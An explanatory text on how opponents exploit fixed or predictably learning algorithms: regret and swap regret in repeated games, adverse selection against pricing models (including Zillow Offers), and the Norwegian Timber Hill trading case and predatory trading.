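Most of the victims described so far did not change while an opponent looked for their mistakes. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls such a model a "sitting duck", because an opponent that finds one mistake can keep exploiting it for as long as the model is in use.

Suppose a program that labels images gets 2% of them wrong. An opponent that submits ordinary images at random needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. If it can submit 10,000 images in total, it then resubmits the mislabeled image for the remaining tries, and the program gets about 99.5% of the 10,000 wrong. To keep that figure to 5%, the program would have to mislabel only about one in 10,000 ordinary images. Players did much the same to the chess program Crafty when they replayed games they had won against it.

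Giving random answers doesn't protect a program if the probabilities are fixed. The opponent only has to find an image that the program gets wrong more than half the time and keep submitting it. Letting the program refuse difficult images makes mistakes rarer, but the opponent can still repeat any that remain.

Goodfellow suggests that models should keep changing while they are in use. His simplest example is a program that remembers every input and refuses to answer the same one twice, which keeps the error rate at or below the original 2%. He doesn't consider this practical, because honest users also send duplicates, such as an email that goes to two people, and an opponent can change the input slightly each time. An opponent with its own copy of the program can also collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. Goodfellow offers arguments rather than experiments, and he acknowledges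 that nobody can yet check beforehand that a model will stay reliable if it keeps training.

A fixed strategy can be safe in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy has no mistakes to repeat. Programs for Go and full no-limit poker have no such strategy to rely on, so if they stay fixed, an opponent can keep exploiting the same mistakes. Retraining a program between attacks removes some of these mistakes, but only after an opponent has exploited them. A victim could instead adjust after every round.

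### Learning without regret

Researchers judge this kind of learner by its regret. This is how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. If the opponent plays a_t and the victim plays b_t in round t, and u is the victim's payoff, the regret over T rounds is

regret = max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

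The obvious method is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this fails, as does every other method without randomness, because an opponent that can predict the next action can make it lose. A standard solution is exponential weights, which plays each action b with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(U_b / h)

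where U_b is the total that b would have earned so far, h is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have won. If the learner has k actions and a well-chosen learning rate, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T).

In rock-paper-scissors, this bound limits the learner's expected loss to about 420 points over 10,000 rounds. The earlier victim, who played rock half the time and never changed, would lose 2,500 to an opponent that always played paper, so learning does protect the victim here.

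The same reasoning applies to every zero-sum game. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an opponent's average winnings against a no-regret learner can't stay above the value of the game. In the meantime, the opponent can still win extra, up to the amount of the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) finds that how much of this extra the opponent can win depends on the learner's update rule, particularly on how slowly the learner reacts.

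### Selling to a mean-based learner

Trade is usually not zero-sum, because a buyer can value an item more than the seller does. In this setting, a learner can have no regret and still do badly.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies "mean-based" learners, which almost never choose an action whose total reward so far is well below the best one's. If an action's total is more than γT behind another's, where T is the number of rounds, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Exponential weights and several other standard methods are mean-based.

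A victim that keeps learning is easy to predict if its opponent knows its payoffs. The opponent can keep the same running payoff totals as the victim and tell which action the victim will probably choose next, without a copy of the victim or records of its past play.

In Braverman and colleagues' example, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. The buyer's value for the item changes at random. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value. With any fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

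The seller can do better by changing the price. The buyer can bid 1 and receive the item, or bid 0 and get nothing. Bidding 1 is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that.

- When its value is 1, the buyer never pays more than the item is worth to it, so it bids 1 throughout.
- When its value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The total stays above zero until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding 1.
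- When its value is 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. The total reaches zero around round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns 1 per round for 200 rounds and then an average of 1/2 per round for 400 rounds, for a total of 400, which is a third more than with a fixed price. By offering more bids and timing each price rise carefully, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's value for the items, which is 600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers.

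Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. A buyer that never bids more than its value is better protected but can still be exploited. In the same example, a seller that lowers its minimum price from 1/2 to 1/4 after a third of the rounds earns 350.

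The research has some connection to real markets. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. This finding doesn't show that the advertisers used mean-based methods or that anyone exploited them.

### Training the victim and then switching

Deng and colleagues show that the same trick works outside auctions. Each cell in the version of their game below lists the opponent's payoff first, then the victim's.

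| Opponent's move | Victim plays Left | Victim plays Mid | Victim plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the victim plays Right. But if the victim expects Bottom, it will play Mid, and the opponent will lose 2.

Suppose the opponent has to announce the probability of each of its moves in advance, and the victim then plays a best response. The most the opponent can earn on average is called its Stackelberg value, which is 0 here. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the victim plays Mid. If it plays Bottom less than half the time, the victim plays Right or Left, and the opponent earns at most 0.

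The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds against a mean-based learner, then Bottom for the next 500. For simplicity, this example assumes that the victim always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Victim's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game over |

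Mid has a very low total payoff after the first half. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the victim's best action, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover. The victim plays Right for 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 900 in total, compared with 0 from any announced strategy. A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually, so the opponent would need a longer game to get this close to 0.9 per round.

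The victim ends with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more. Its regret is therefore zero, even though the opponent manipulated it for almost half the game.

### Swap regret

A stricter measure, swap regret, does detect this mistake. It groups the rounds by the action the victim chose and calculates how much the victim could have gained by replacing that action with another throughout the group. In the 450 rounds when the victim played Right, Mid would have earned it 1 each time, so its swap regret is 450.

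A learner can keep swap regret low by keeping separate totals for each action it uses. Hartline explains how this protects the victim in Deng and colleagues' game. When the victim switches to Right, it starts a new set of totals. After the opponent plays Bottom once, these are −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right. Mid already has the highest total, so the opponent's plan fails.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret:

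1. Take all the rounds in which the victim played one particular action, and work out how often the opponent made each move in them.
2. If the victim has no swap regret, its action was a best response to that mixture of moves.
3. The opponent could therefore have announced the mixture in advance and received the same response. By definition, this earns it no more than the Stackelberg value.
4. This is true for each of the victim's actions, so it is also true of the average over the whole game.

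The opponent then has no reason to train the victim to expect one strategy and switch to another. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes that the opponent's best long-run plan is to play its Stackelberg strategy every round. If the victim has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to ensure this. With more actions, low swap regret is necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that against any learner without it, an opponent can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value in some game.

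The protection removes only what the opponent gains by manipulating the learning process, and the Stackelberg value can still be high. In the auction example, the seller can charge the best fixed price, and a price of 1 would leave the buyer with nothing.

The protection from learning can also take a long time to arrive. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, but the victim loses only ε by choosing the action the opponent wants. If the victim's average swap regret is r, the opponent can earn up to r/ε per round. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.005, the opponent can earn 0.5 per round while the victim loses only 0.005. The opponent's gain disappears only when the victim's regret becomes small compared with ε.

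### Does faster learning help?

The mean-based buyer loses money because it reacts too slowly to a price rise. Hartline points out that a higher learning rate helps a learner adjust quickly but also makes it more sensitive to misleading results.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) gives an example with three actions per side. The victim uses online gradient descent, which moves its probabilities a step towards the action that would have had the highest payoff in the latest round. The opponent waits until the victim is certain to play one action and then changes its own move. By repeating this, the opponent ensures that the victim always adjusts too late, and gets an average payoff of 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

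The paper finds that bidders with a fixed budget can avoid this problem if they adjust only one number, which controls how far they hold back their bids. The opponent can push that number up or down, but it can't make the victim cycle as it can with three probabilities.

Learners that explore have another weakness. Some choose the action with the highest plausible payoff, which leads them to try actions they have little data on. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that in certain games an opponent can make an action yield high rewards at first, as a "honeypot", and later gain from the victim's inflated estimate of it. The opponent gives up some payoff to provide the early rewards, but it can still finish above its Stackelberg value.

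Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, found a direct trade-off between speed and robustness. They studied a class of games with a single equilibrium, such as companies deciding how much to produce. Each agent sees only its own payoff and adjusts its action until the group settles at the equilibrium. The opponent tampers with the payoffs one agent sees, rather than choosing real situations through legal moves.

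The opponent alters one agent's payoffs so that a different action seems best. That agent changes its behaviour, the others respond, and the group settles into a different equilibrium. Yao and colleagues designed the false payoffs to match the true ones at that equilibrium, so the opponent has to falsify less as the agents approach it. Misleading a group that settles quickly therefore takes less falsification in total.

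Yao and colleagues compared two learning methods. With the slower one, the agents' distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6), and the total falsification needed over T rounds grows no faster than T^(8/9). With the faster one, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/4), and the falsification grows no faster than T^(5/6). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the limits on falsification are about 215,000 for the slower method and 100,000 for the faster one. These are upper limits for one attack, so they don't prove by themselves that the faster method is easier to attack. But they also analysed how much tampering each method could tolerate, and found that slowing the learning increased that amount.

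Slow learners aren't necessarily safer against legal moves. The victim in Deng and colleagues' game saw its true payoffs throughout but lost because its totals changed too slowly. Keeping separate totals for each action helped because the victim could then discard irrelevant history when it changed its behaviour.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

Ordinary swap regret isn't enough in auctions and poker, where players have private information or make several decisions in a row. A strategy in these games is a plan for many situations, and different mixtures of plans can produce the same average behaviour. Swap regret, the amount a player could have gained by swapping plans, therefore depends on which mixture we assume.

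Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solve this by considering every way of splitting both sides' average play into pairs of strategies and taking the lowest regret that any split gives, which they call profile swap regret. They prove that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in two-player games of this kind. Over T rounds, their learning method limits the opponent's total gain above its Stackelberg value to roughly √T, so this extra gain per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. The method runs in reasonable time, although calculating the exact profile swap regret of a past game is computationally hard.

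Auctions allow a simpler solution. Braverman and colleagues noticed that their buyer kept overpaying when it valued the item at 1/2, after it had already learned to stop when it valued the item at 1/4. They designed a learner that also compares its results with those it would have got by playing as it does when its value is lower. Against this learner, a seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

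Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that bidders can keep a standard method such as exponential weights if they use it to adjust a single bidding rule instead of learning separately for each value. Under this rule, a higher value never leads to a lower bid. Each bidder represents the rule by the share of its possible values assigned to each bid. If all the bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can't stay above that of the best one-round auction, even if the seller changes the auction format every round. The formats must let bidders pay nothing by bidding zero, and a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning.

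Zhao cites a proof that it is computationally hard in general for an opponent to find a nearly optimal plan against exponential weights. By contrast, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that an opponent can calculate its Stackelberg value efficiently if it knows both sides' payoffs. An opponent can also profit without an optimal plan, as the simple switch from Top to Bottom shows.

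A learner can also mislead its opponent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that behaves as if it had different payoffs. Whenever the opponent tries its Stackelberg strategy, the learner responds badly, until the opponent abandons that strategy. Otherwise the learner learns normally, and it keeps its swap regret low. This works even if the opponent started with correct information about the learner's payoffs.

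Learners are harder to protect when one opponent faces several of them, as when the owner of an online marketplace sets the rules for many sellers. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that an opponent can manipulate a group even if each member has no swap regret.

In one example, two learners each choose between two actions, and the opponent earns more when they choose differently. If the opponent alternates between its own two moves, each learner keeps choosing each action about half the time, so they disagree in about half the rounds. If the opponent instead picks its moves at random with any fixed probabilities, the learners' past results eventually push them towards the same action, and they disagree less often. The advantage of alternating never disappears, but the proof guarantees an advantage of only about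 0.00001 per round.

Collina and colleagues also construct learning rules that prevent such manipulation without requiring the learners to share secret random numbers. The learners must compute an equilibrium of a new game in every round, which can be extremely slow in large games. The paper proves that no efficient method can provide this protection in every game unless a widely held assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria is false.

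## Why does a pricing model lose money when others choose which prices to accept?

A company that posts prices and trades with anyone who accepts them can lose money to people who only say yes or no. Its weak cases are the items its model misprices, and customers who know what those items are worth accept the offers that favour them. They don't need a model of the company, because it posts its prices. They also don't need to plan carefully, as the sellers who exploited learning buyers did when changing their prices.

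These customers don't have to be hostile, or even know that a model set the price. In the second-hand example, one seller searched for overvalued items. A thousand owners with one item each can cause the same loss if each compares the offer with what they know about their own item. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning the loss a party suffers when better-informed counterparties accept only the offers that are wrong in their favour.

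### How bad cars drive out good ones

The term comes from insurance. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used it to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance at any price. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, so the average cost of covering the rest rises and the insurer has to raise the premium again. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. Selection may not explain the whole gap, since many people got insurance through their jobs and would have lost it at retirement.

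Akerlof's main example is the used-car market, where owners know whether their cars are any good and buyers don't. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $20,000, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If the buyer offers $14,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will accept. Those cars are worth $7,000 to their owners on average and $10,500 to the buyer, who loses $3,500 per car. If every owner accepted, the average car would be worth $15,000 to the buyer, who would gain $1,000 per car.

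Lowering the offer doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then refuse to sell. At $10,000 the buyer gets cars worth $7,500 on average, and at any price p the average is 0.75p. A buyer who relies on the average value of all cars will keep losing money, while one who understands the problem won't buy at all, even though every car is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

### What a dealer has to charge

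Markets with informed traders can survive if enough people trade for reasons other than having better information. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out what prices a dealer must set in such a market. The dealer quotes one price for selling a share and a lower one for buying it, and each customer can accept either price or leave.

Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal chance. A share μ of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell with equal chance at any price because they need to invest or raise cash. If the dealer sells at price A, there are two kinds of sale to consider. With probability μ/2, the customer knows that the asset is worth 100 and buys it, and the dealer loses 100 − A. With probability (1 − μ)/2, an uninformed customer buys, and the dealer gains A − 50 on average. The dealer breaks even when

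(μ/2)(100 − A) = ((1 − μ)/2)(A − 50)

which gives A = 50(1 + μ). The same reasoning gives a break-even buying price of 50(1 − μ).

If 10% of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 55 and buys at 45. Over 1,000 customers, each trading a different asset of this kind, the 100 informed customers gain an average of 45 each, or 4,500 in total. The 900 uninformed customers lose an average of 5 each, also 4,500 in total. The gap between the two prices therefore covers the dealer's losses to informed customers, at the uninformed customers' expense. A dealer who bought and sold at 50 would lose 5,000 to the informed customers and earn nothing from the others.

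An estimate of 50 is correct for the average asset but too low for the average asset that customers buy. Of the 500 customers who buy, 50 know that their asset is worth 100. About half of the other 450 buy one worth 100 by chance, and the rest buy one worth nothing. The assets they all buy are therefore worth 55 on average. To break even, a pricing model has to account for what a customer's decision to buy implies about the asset's value.

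Glosten and Milgrom's dealer also learns from each trade. After a customer buys at 55, the dealer considers the asset 55% likely to be worth 100. The next customer can sell at 50 or buy at about 60. As trading continues, the buying and selling prices approach the true value and the gap between them shrinks. A trader could exploit this learning by buying just to push the price up, but an informed customer can profit without doing so.

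The dealer can't always recover its losses by widening the gap, because uninformed customers may refuse to trade. Suppose their chance of buying falls steadily from 100% at a price of 0 to nothing at a price of 100. The break-even selling price is then

A = 50 + 50μ/(1 − μ)

which is 55.6 when 10% of customers are informed and 75 when a third are. When half are informed it reaches 100, and nobody has a reason to buy. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a market can stay closed, because without trades the dealer learns nothing about the asset's value.

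### Buying homes by algorithm

Several American companies, known as iBuyers, have used pricing models to make quick cash offers on homes, which they try to resell within a few months. Unlike a share dealer, an iBuyer buys each home only once. The owner's acceptance may help the company price similar homes later, but comes too late to change the price of that one.

Suppose a company makes offers on homes that would each sell for 100 on the open market. Its model values half of them at 105 and the other half at 95, so it is right on average. The company offers 3 less than the estimate, and owners who want a quick sale will accept 97 or more. They accept the offers of 102 and refuse those of 92. The company's offers average 97, but it pays 2 more than the market price for every home it buys.

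If the company instead offers 8 less than the estimate, owners accept the offers of 97 and refuse those of 87. It then makes 3 on each home it buys, but it buys only half the homes. With a perfect model, it could make 3 on all of them.

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied iBuyers in five housing markets, including Phoenix and Dallas, from 2013 to 2018. The companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes, or about $9,000 less on an average home. Owners seem to have accepted the lower price because an ordinary sale took about 90 days. The companies then resold the homes for 1.6% more than other sellers got.

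Recorded details such as size, age and location explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices, compared with 68% for other buyers' prices. This suggests that other buyers also responded to things missing from the records, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. The owner knows about these too. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so the companies have to rely on information from the seller.

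Buchak and colleagues used sales from before the iBuyers arrived to identify the homes that were hardest to price from recorded details. The companies bought none of the hardest quarter, even in areas where they were active. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were hard to price. This is good evidence of adverse selection, because random pricing errors would make returns more variable but not lower on average. The evidence is indirect, though, because records of completed sales don't show which offers owners refused.

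Inspecting each home more carefully would reduce the errors, but it would take away the speed that is the main reason to sell to an iBuyer. In Buchak and colleagues' model of the market, iBuyers close a sale in 15 days and have about 5% of the market. Their share falls below 1% if closing takes ten days longer, and below 2% if they keep their speed but price much less accurately. Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can attract enough owners of problem homes to make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

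### Zillow's losses

Zillow runs a large American property website and started buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its Homes segment, which was almost entirely Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. It later reported that the segment lost $881 million in all of 2021. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020, according to Grice, a journalist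 at the trade publication RISMedia.

On its earnings call, Zillow said it had aimed to keep its average result per home within 2% of breaking even. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company had set out to be a market maker, earning money by providing a service to sellers. It had come to look more like a trader betting on house prices with borrowed money.

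### Selection, a turn in the market or deliberate overbidding?

Barton blamed forecasting. Zillow had to predict a home's sale price three to six months ahead, and during the pandemic its predictions were badly wrong in both directions. Delays in renovating and reselling homes made this worse by exposing the company to price changes for longer.

Adverse selection alone can't explain the swing in Zillow's results. Selection lowers a buyer's profit, but Zillow's second-quarter profit was well above its target, probably because house prices had risen faster than it expected. When prices later fell short of its forecasts, Zillow would have lost money even if owners had accepted its offers at random.

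But forecasting errors can also lead to selection. Suppose Zillow expected prices in one city to rise by 5% and included some of that rise in its offers. If the forecast was too high, owners there could benefit without knowing it, simply by noticing that Zillow was offering more than their neighbours were getting. The company would then buy the most homes where its forecasts were most over-optimistic.

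In a 2022 revision of their paper that discusses Zillow, Buchak and colleagues argue that the 2021 market was especially bad for iBuyers because homes were selling so quickly. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. An owner who can sell that quickly has little reason to accept an iBuyer's lower price, unless the home has a problem the iBuyer missed. In the paper's model of such a market, roughly 80% of the homes that an iBuyer judges to be good and buys are actually bad.

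This is a plausible account of Zillow's losses, but the researchers based the model on data from 2013 to 2018 and had no records of Zillow's offers in 2021. They also say an iBuyer should have bought fewer homes in these conditions, and that Zillow's competitors seem to have done so in late 2021. But RISMedia (2021) reported that Opendoor, a rival iBuyer, bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter, 79% more than in the second.

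Opendoor also stayed in business, which suggests that the turn in the market didn't by itself force Zillow to stop buying homes. The comparison is weak, though, because Zillow had a profitable website to fall back on and could give up the business more easily. Another competitor, Redfin, closed its home-buying programme in 2022.

Investors who sued Zillow have a different explanation. Their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), alleges that Zillow's managers decided the pricing model was valuing homes too low and causing the company to miss its purchase targets. In an effort called Project Ketchup, Zillow allegedly raised its offers above the model's prices and overpaid significantly as a result. According to a summary of the allegations by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022), Zillow had also stopped using its pricing experts for initial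 offers in some markets. The allegations haven't been proven, but they fit the unusually high second-quarter profit, which could have convinced managers that their offers were too low.

Overbidding and selection can produce the same loss per home. In the example with homes worth 100, the company offered 102 for half of them and 92 for the rest, and bought only the first half. If managers added 5 to every offer, the offers would be 107 and 97, and every owner would accept, so there would be no selection. The company would still pay an average of 102 per home, but it would buy twice as many homes and lose twice as much in total.

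Zillow said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it. When so few owners accept, overpriced offers can make up a much larger share of purchases than of offers. Suppose Zillow made 1,000 offers and 100 of them were too high. If owners accepted 60 of those and 40 of the other 900, Zillow would buy 100 homes and overpay for 60 of them. If owners accepted the same number of offers but their decisions had nothing to do with Zillow's errors, it would overpay for only about 10.

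Zillow's own records could help show whether selection was important. If it was, the homes whose owners refused its offers should have later sold for more, relative to those offers, than the homes it bought, after adjusting for changes in the market. The investors' lawsuit may reveal more of the company's pricing decisions. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has set the trial for September 2027.

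## How do traders profit from a trading program's predictable reactions?

Homeowners who dealt with Zillow could only accept or refuse its offers. In a stock market, traders can also change the prices they get, because many trading programs adjust their prices automatically after each trade. A trader who knows how a program will react can make some trades to move its price and others to profit from the new price.

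### The program that moved its prices after every trade

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders separately worked out how to profit from the predictable reactions of a program run by Timber Hill, a firm specialising in automated trading. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The fullest account is the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), which decided whether they had committed a crime.

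Timber Hill's program acted as a dealer, offering to buy and sell certain shares all day. Like Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, it raised its prices after a customer bought. In some shares that few people traded, it moved both its buying and selling prices after every trade, whatever the size, even though a purchase of ten shares is usually a weaker sign of an informed customer than a purchase of a thousand.

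The traders took advantage of this in three phases:

1. They bought a fairly large number of shares at the program's normal selling price. The confirmation told them that Timber Hill was the seller, and the program raised both its prices.
2. They bought a small number of shares at the new price, leaving most of the shares on offer. The program withdrew the rest and raised both its prices again. The traders repeated this several times.
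3. Once the program's buying price was high enough, they sold all their shares back to it. If this took several trades, the program lowered its prices after each one, so the last shares sold for less than the first.

They also did the reverse, selling many shares, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back for less.

Neither trader needed the program's code. Information Age reported in 2010 that Larsen had told a Norwegian newspaper he had not set out to trick the program. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said. His model of the program was a rule of thumb, which he could test again at little cost with each small purchase.

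Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about 5,500 kroner per instance. Brokerage fees reduced these gains somewhat, and the traders occasionally lost money.

### Why small purchases were enough

Suppose the program starts by buying at 98 and selling at 100, and moves both prices by 1 after each trade.

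| Trader's action | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 101 |
| Buys 10 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Buys 10 | 102 | 101 | 103 |
| Buys 10 | 103 | 102 | 104 |
| Buys 10 | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Buys 10 | 105 | 104 | 106 |
| Sells 350 | 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Sells 350 | 103 | 102 | 104 |
| Sells 350 | 102 | 101 | 103 |

The trader pays 105,150 for 1,050 shares and sells them for 108,150, a profit of 3,000. The 50 shares from the small purchases cost 103 each on average and sell for the same, so they earn nothing. The trader buys them to raise the price at which the first 1,000 sell.

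With only two small purchases, the trader would roughly break even, because the rise in price would just cover both the gap between the program's buying and selling prices and the fall in price during the sale. Each further small purchase adds about 1,000 to the profit.

The trick fails if the program takes trade size into account. If it moved its prices by 1 for every 1,000 shares traded, a purchase of ten shares would raise them by only 0.01, and the same trades would lose about 1,400.

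The court said that, besides the program's design, the traders needed a market with few other buyers and sellers and had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes. In the example, another shareholder could sell to the program at 104 before the trader did. Someone else could also offer shares at 102, and the trader's next small purchases would then come from that person and not move the program's prices.

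### Was it market manipulation?

The Oslo exchange's surveillance system automatically flagged the trades several times. On 14 March 2008, the exchange halted trading in one share, Odfjell B, because its price had become so unstable. A district court convicted both men in 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to hand over 270,000 kroner between them. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012.

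The judges largely agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of market manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading impression of demand, and the resulting prices were artificial. It made no difference that the trades were real or that the traders could lose money on them. The artificial price did not have to last, either. The court cited a European case in which a trader held a share's price down at €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that time. The price soon settled at €80.15.

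The judges disagreed about whether the case fell under an unwritten exception for conduct that the law was not meant to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that the traders had clearly intended to move the price and had no worthy purpose in doing so. She still voted to acquit, though with some doubt, for several reasons:

- The court's experts and others in the industry considered the method acceptable, and ordinary trading also involves predicting how others will act.
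- The traders acted openly and gave no false information. The price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its system.
- They were small traders and moved prices only briefly. They usually left shares unsold at the lower price, so other investors had little reason to think that the share was too cheap.
- Their trading removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

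Webster also argued that a firm might knowingly choose a program that others can exploit, if a better one would cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to let criminal law protect such a choice by limiting how other investors could respond.

Judge Tønder dissented because he saw no legitimate reason to create an artificial price solely to profit from it. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the financial regulator. He also rejected the comparison with someone who outwits a bad trader. He argued that a person who traded like this program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not correct itself, and the traders kept exploiting it for months.

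Timber Hill's program was what Goodfellow calls a sitting duck. Tønder had some evidence that the effects reached beyond the firm. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. But nobody showed that anyone other than Timber Hill had lost money.

### Momentum ignition

Timber Hill's program both raised the price and bought the shares back. Manheim's example from financial markets is momentum ignition, in which the opponent starts a price move and relies on other traders to continue it.

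The usual victims are programs or people who follow trends. They buy when a price has risen quickly, because such rises have often continued in the past.

Suppose a trader quietly buys 1,000 shares at 100, then quickly buys 200 more at an average of 101 to start a price rise. If trend followers join in, the trader sells all 1,200 at an average of 103 and makes 3,400. If they don't, the trader's own sales push the price back down, and selling at an average of 99 loses 1,400. The plan pays on average only if the trend followers join in more than about 29% of the time.

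Momentum ignition is riskier than trading against Timber Hill. A trader could see after each small purchase whether Timber Hill's program had reacted, and stop if it hadn't. A trader attempting momentum ignition has to buy enough to start a trend before finding out whether anyone will follow, and may not know who is watching.

Whether traders can legally profit from reactions they provoke depends on the details. Norway's Supreme Court discussed a respected investor whose purchases lead others to buy the same share. The court thought the investor could not be punished without some other deception, even if the plan from the start was to sell to these followers. Later European law is stricter, and the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 lists orders that start or strengthen a trend as an example of how a trader can send a misleading signal.

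### Trading against someone who has to sell

A victim can also be predictable because it has no choice. A fund that has borrowed money may have to sell its shares quickly when the lender demands repayment. Other traders who know this can profit by selling first and buying back later. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) analysed this in *Predatory Trading*.

Their model has a few large traders and many long-term investors. The long-term investors will hold more shares only if the price is lower, so the price is

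p = μ − λ(S − X)

where μ is the share's expected final value, S is the total number of shares and X is the number held by the large traders. The remaining S − X shares belong to the long-term investors, and λ is how much the price falls for each extra share they have to hold. One large trader then gets into difficulty and must sell everything. The others know this, and nobody can sell more than a certain amount at a time without paying extra.

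Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for every 1,000 shares that the large traders sell. A fund has to sell 10,000 shares. If nobody else trades, the price falls steadily from 100 to 90, and the fund receives an average of 95 per share, or 950,000 in total.

Now suppose another large trader, the predator, also owns 10,000 shares and sells them at the same speed as the fund. The price falls to 80, and both receive an average of 90 per share. The predator then buys its 10,000 shares back while the price rises from 80 to 90, paying an average of 85 per share. It ends with the same number of shares as before and a profit of 50,000. The fund receives 900,000, 50,000 less than it would have received without the predator. The long-term investors end up with 10,000 extra shares and pay 950,000 for them in either case, so the predator's whole profit comes from the fund.

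When traders exploit a fund's predictable selling, they sell too and buy back later, so the price falls too far and then recovers. The effect is smaller when several of these traders compete, because each wants to buy back before the others. They start buying while the fund is still selling, which supports the price.

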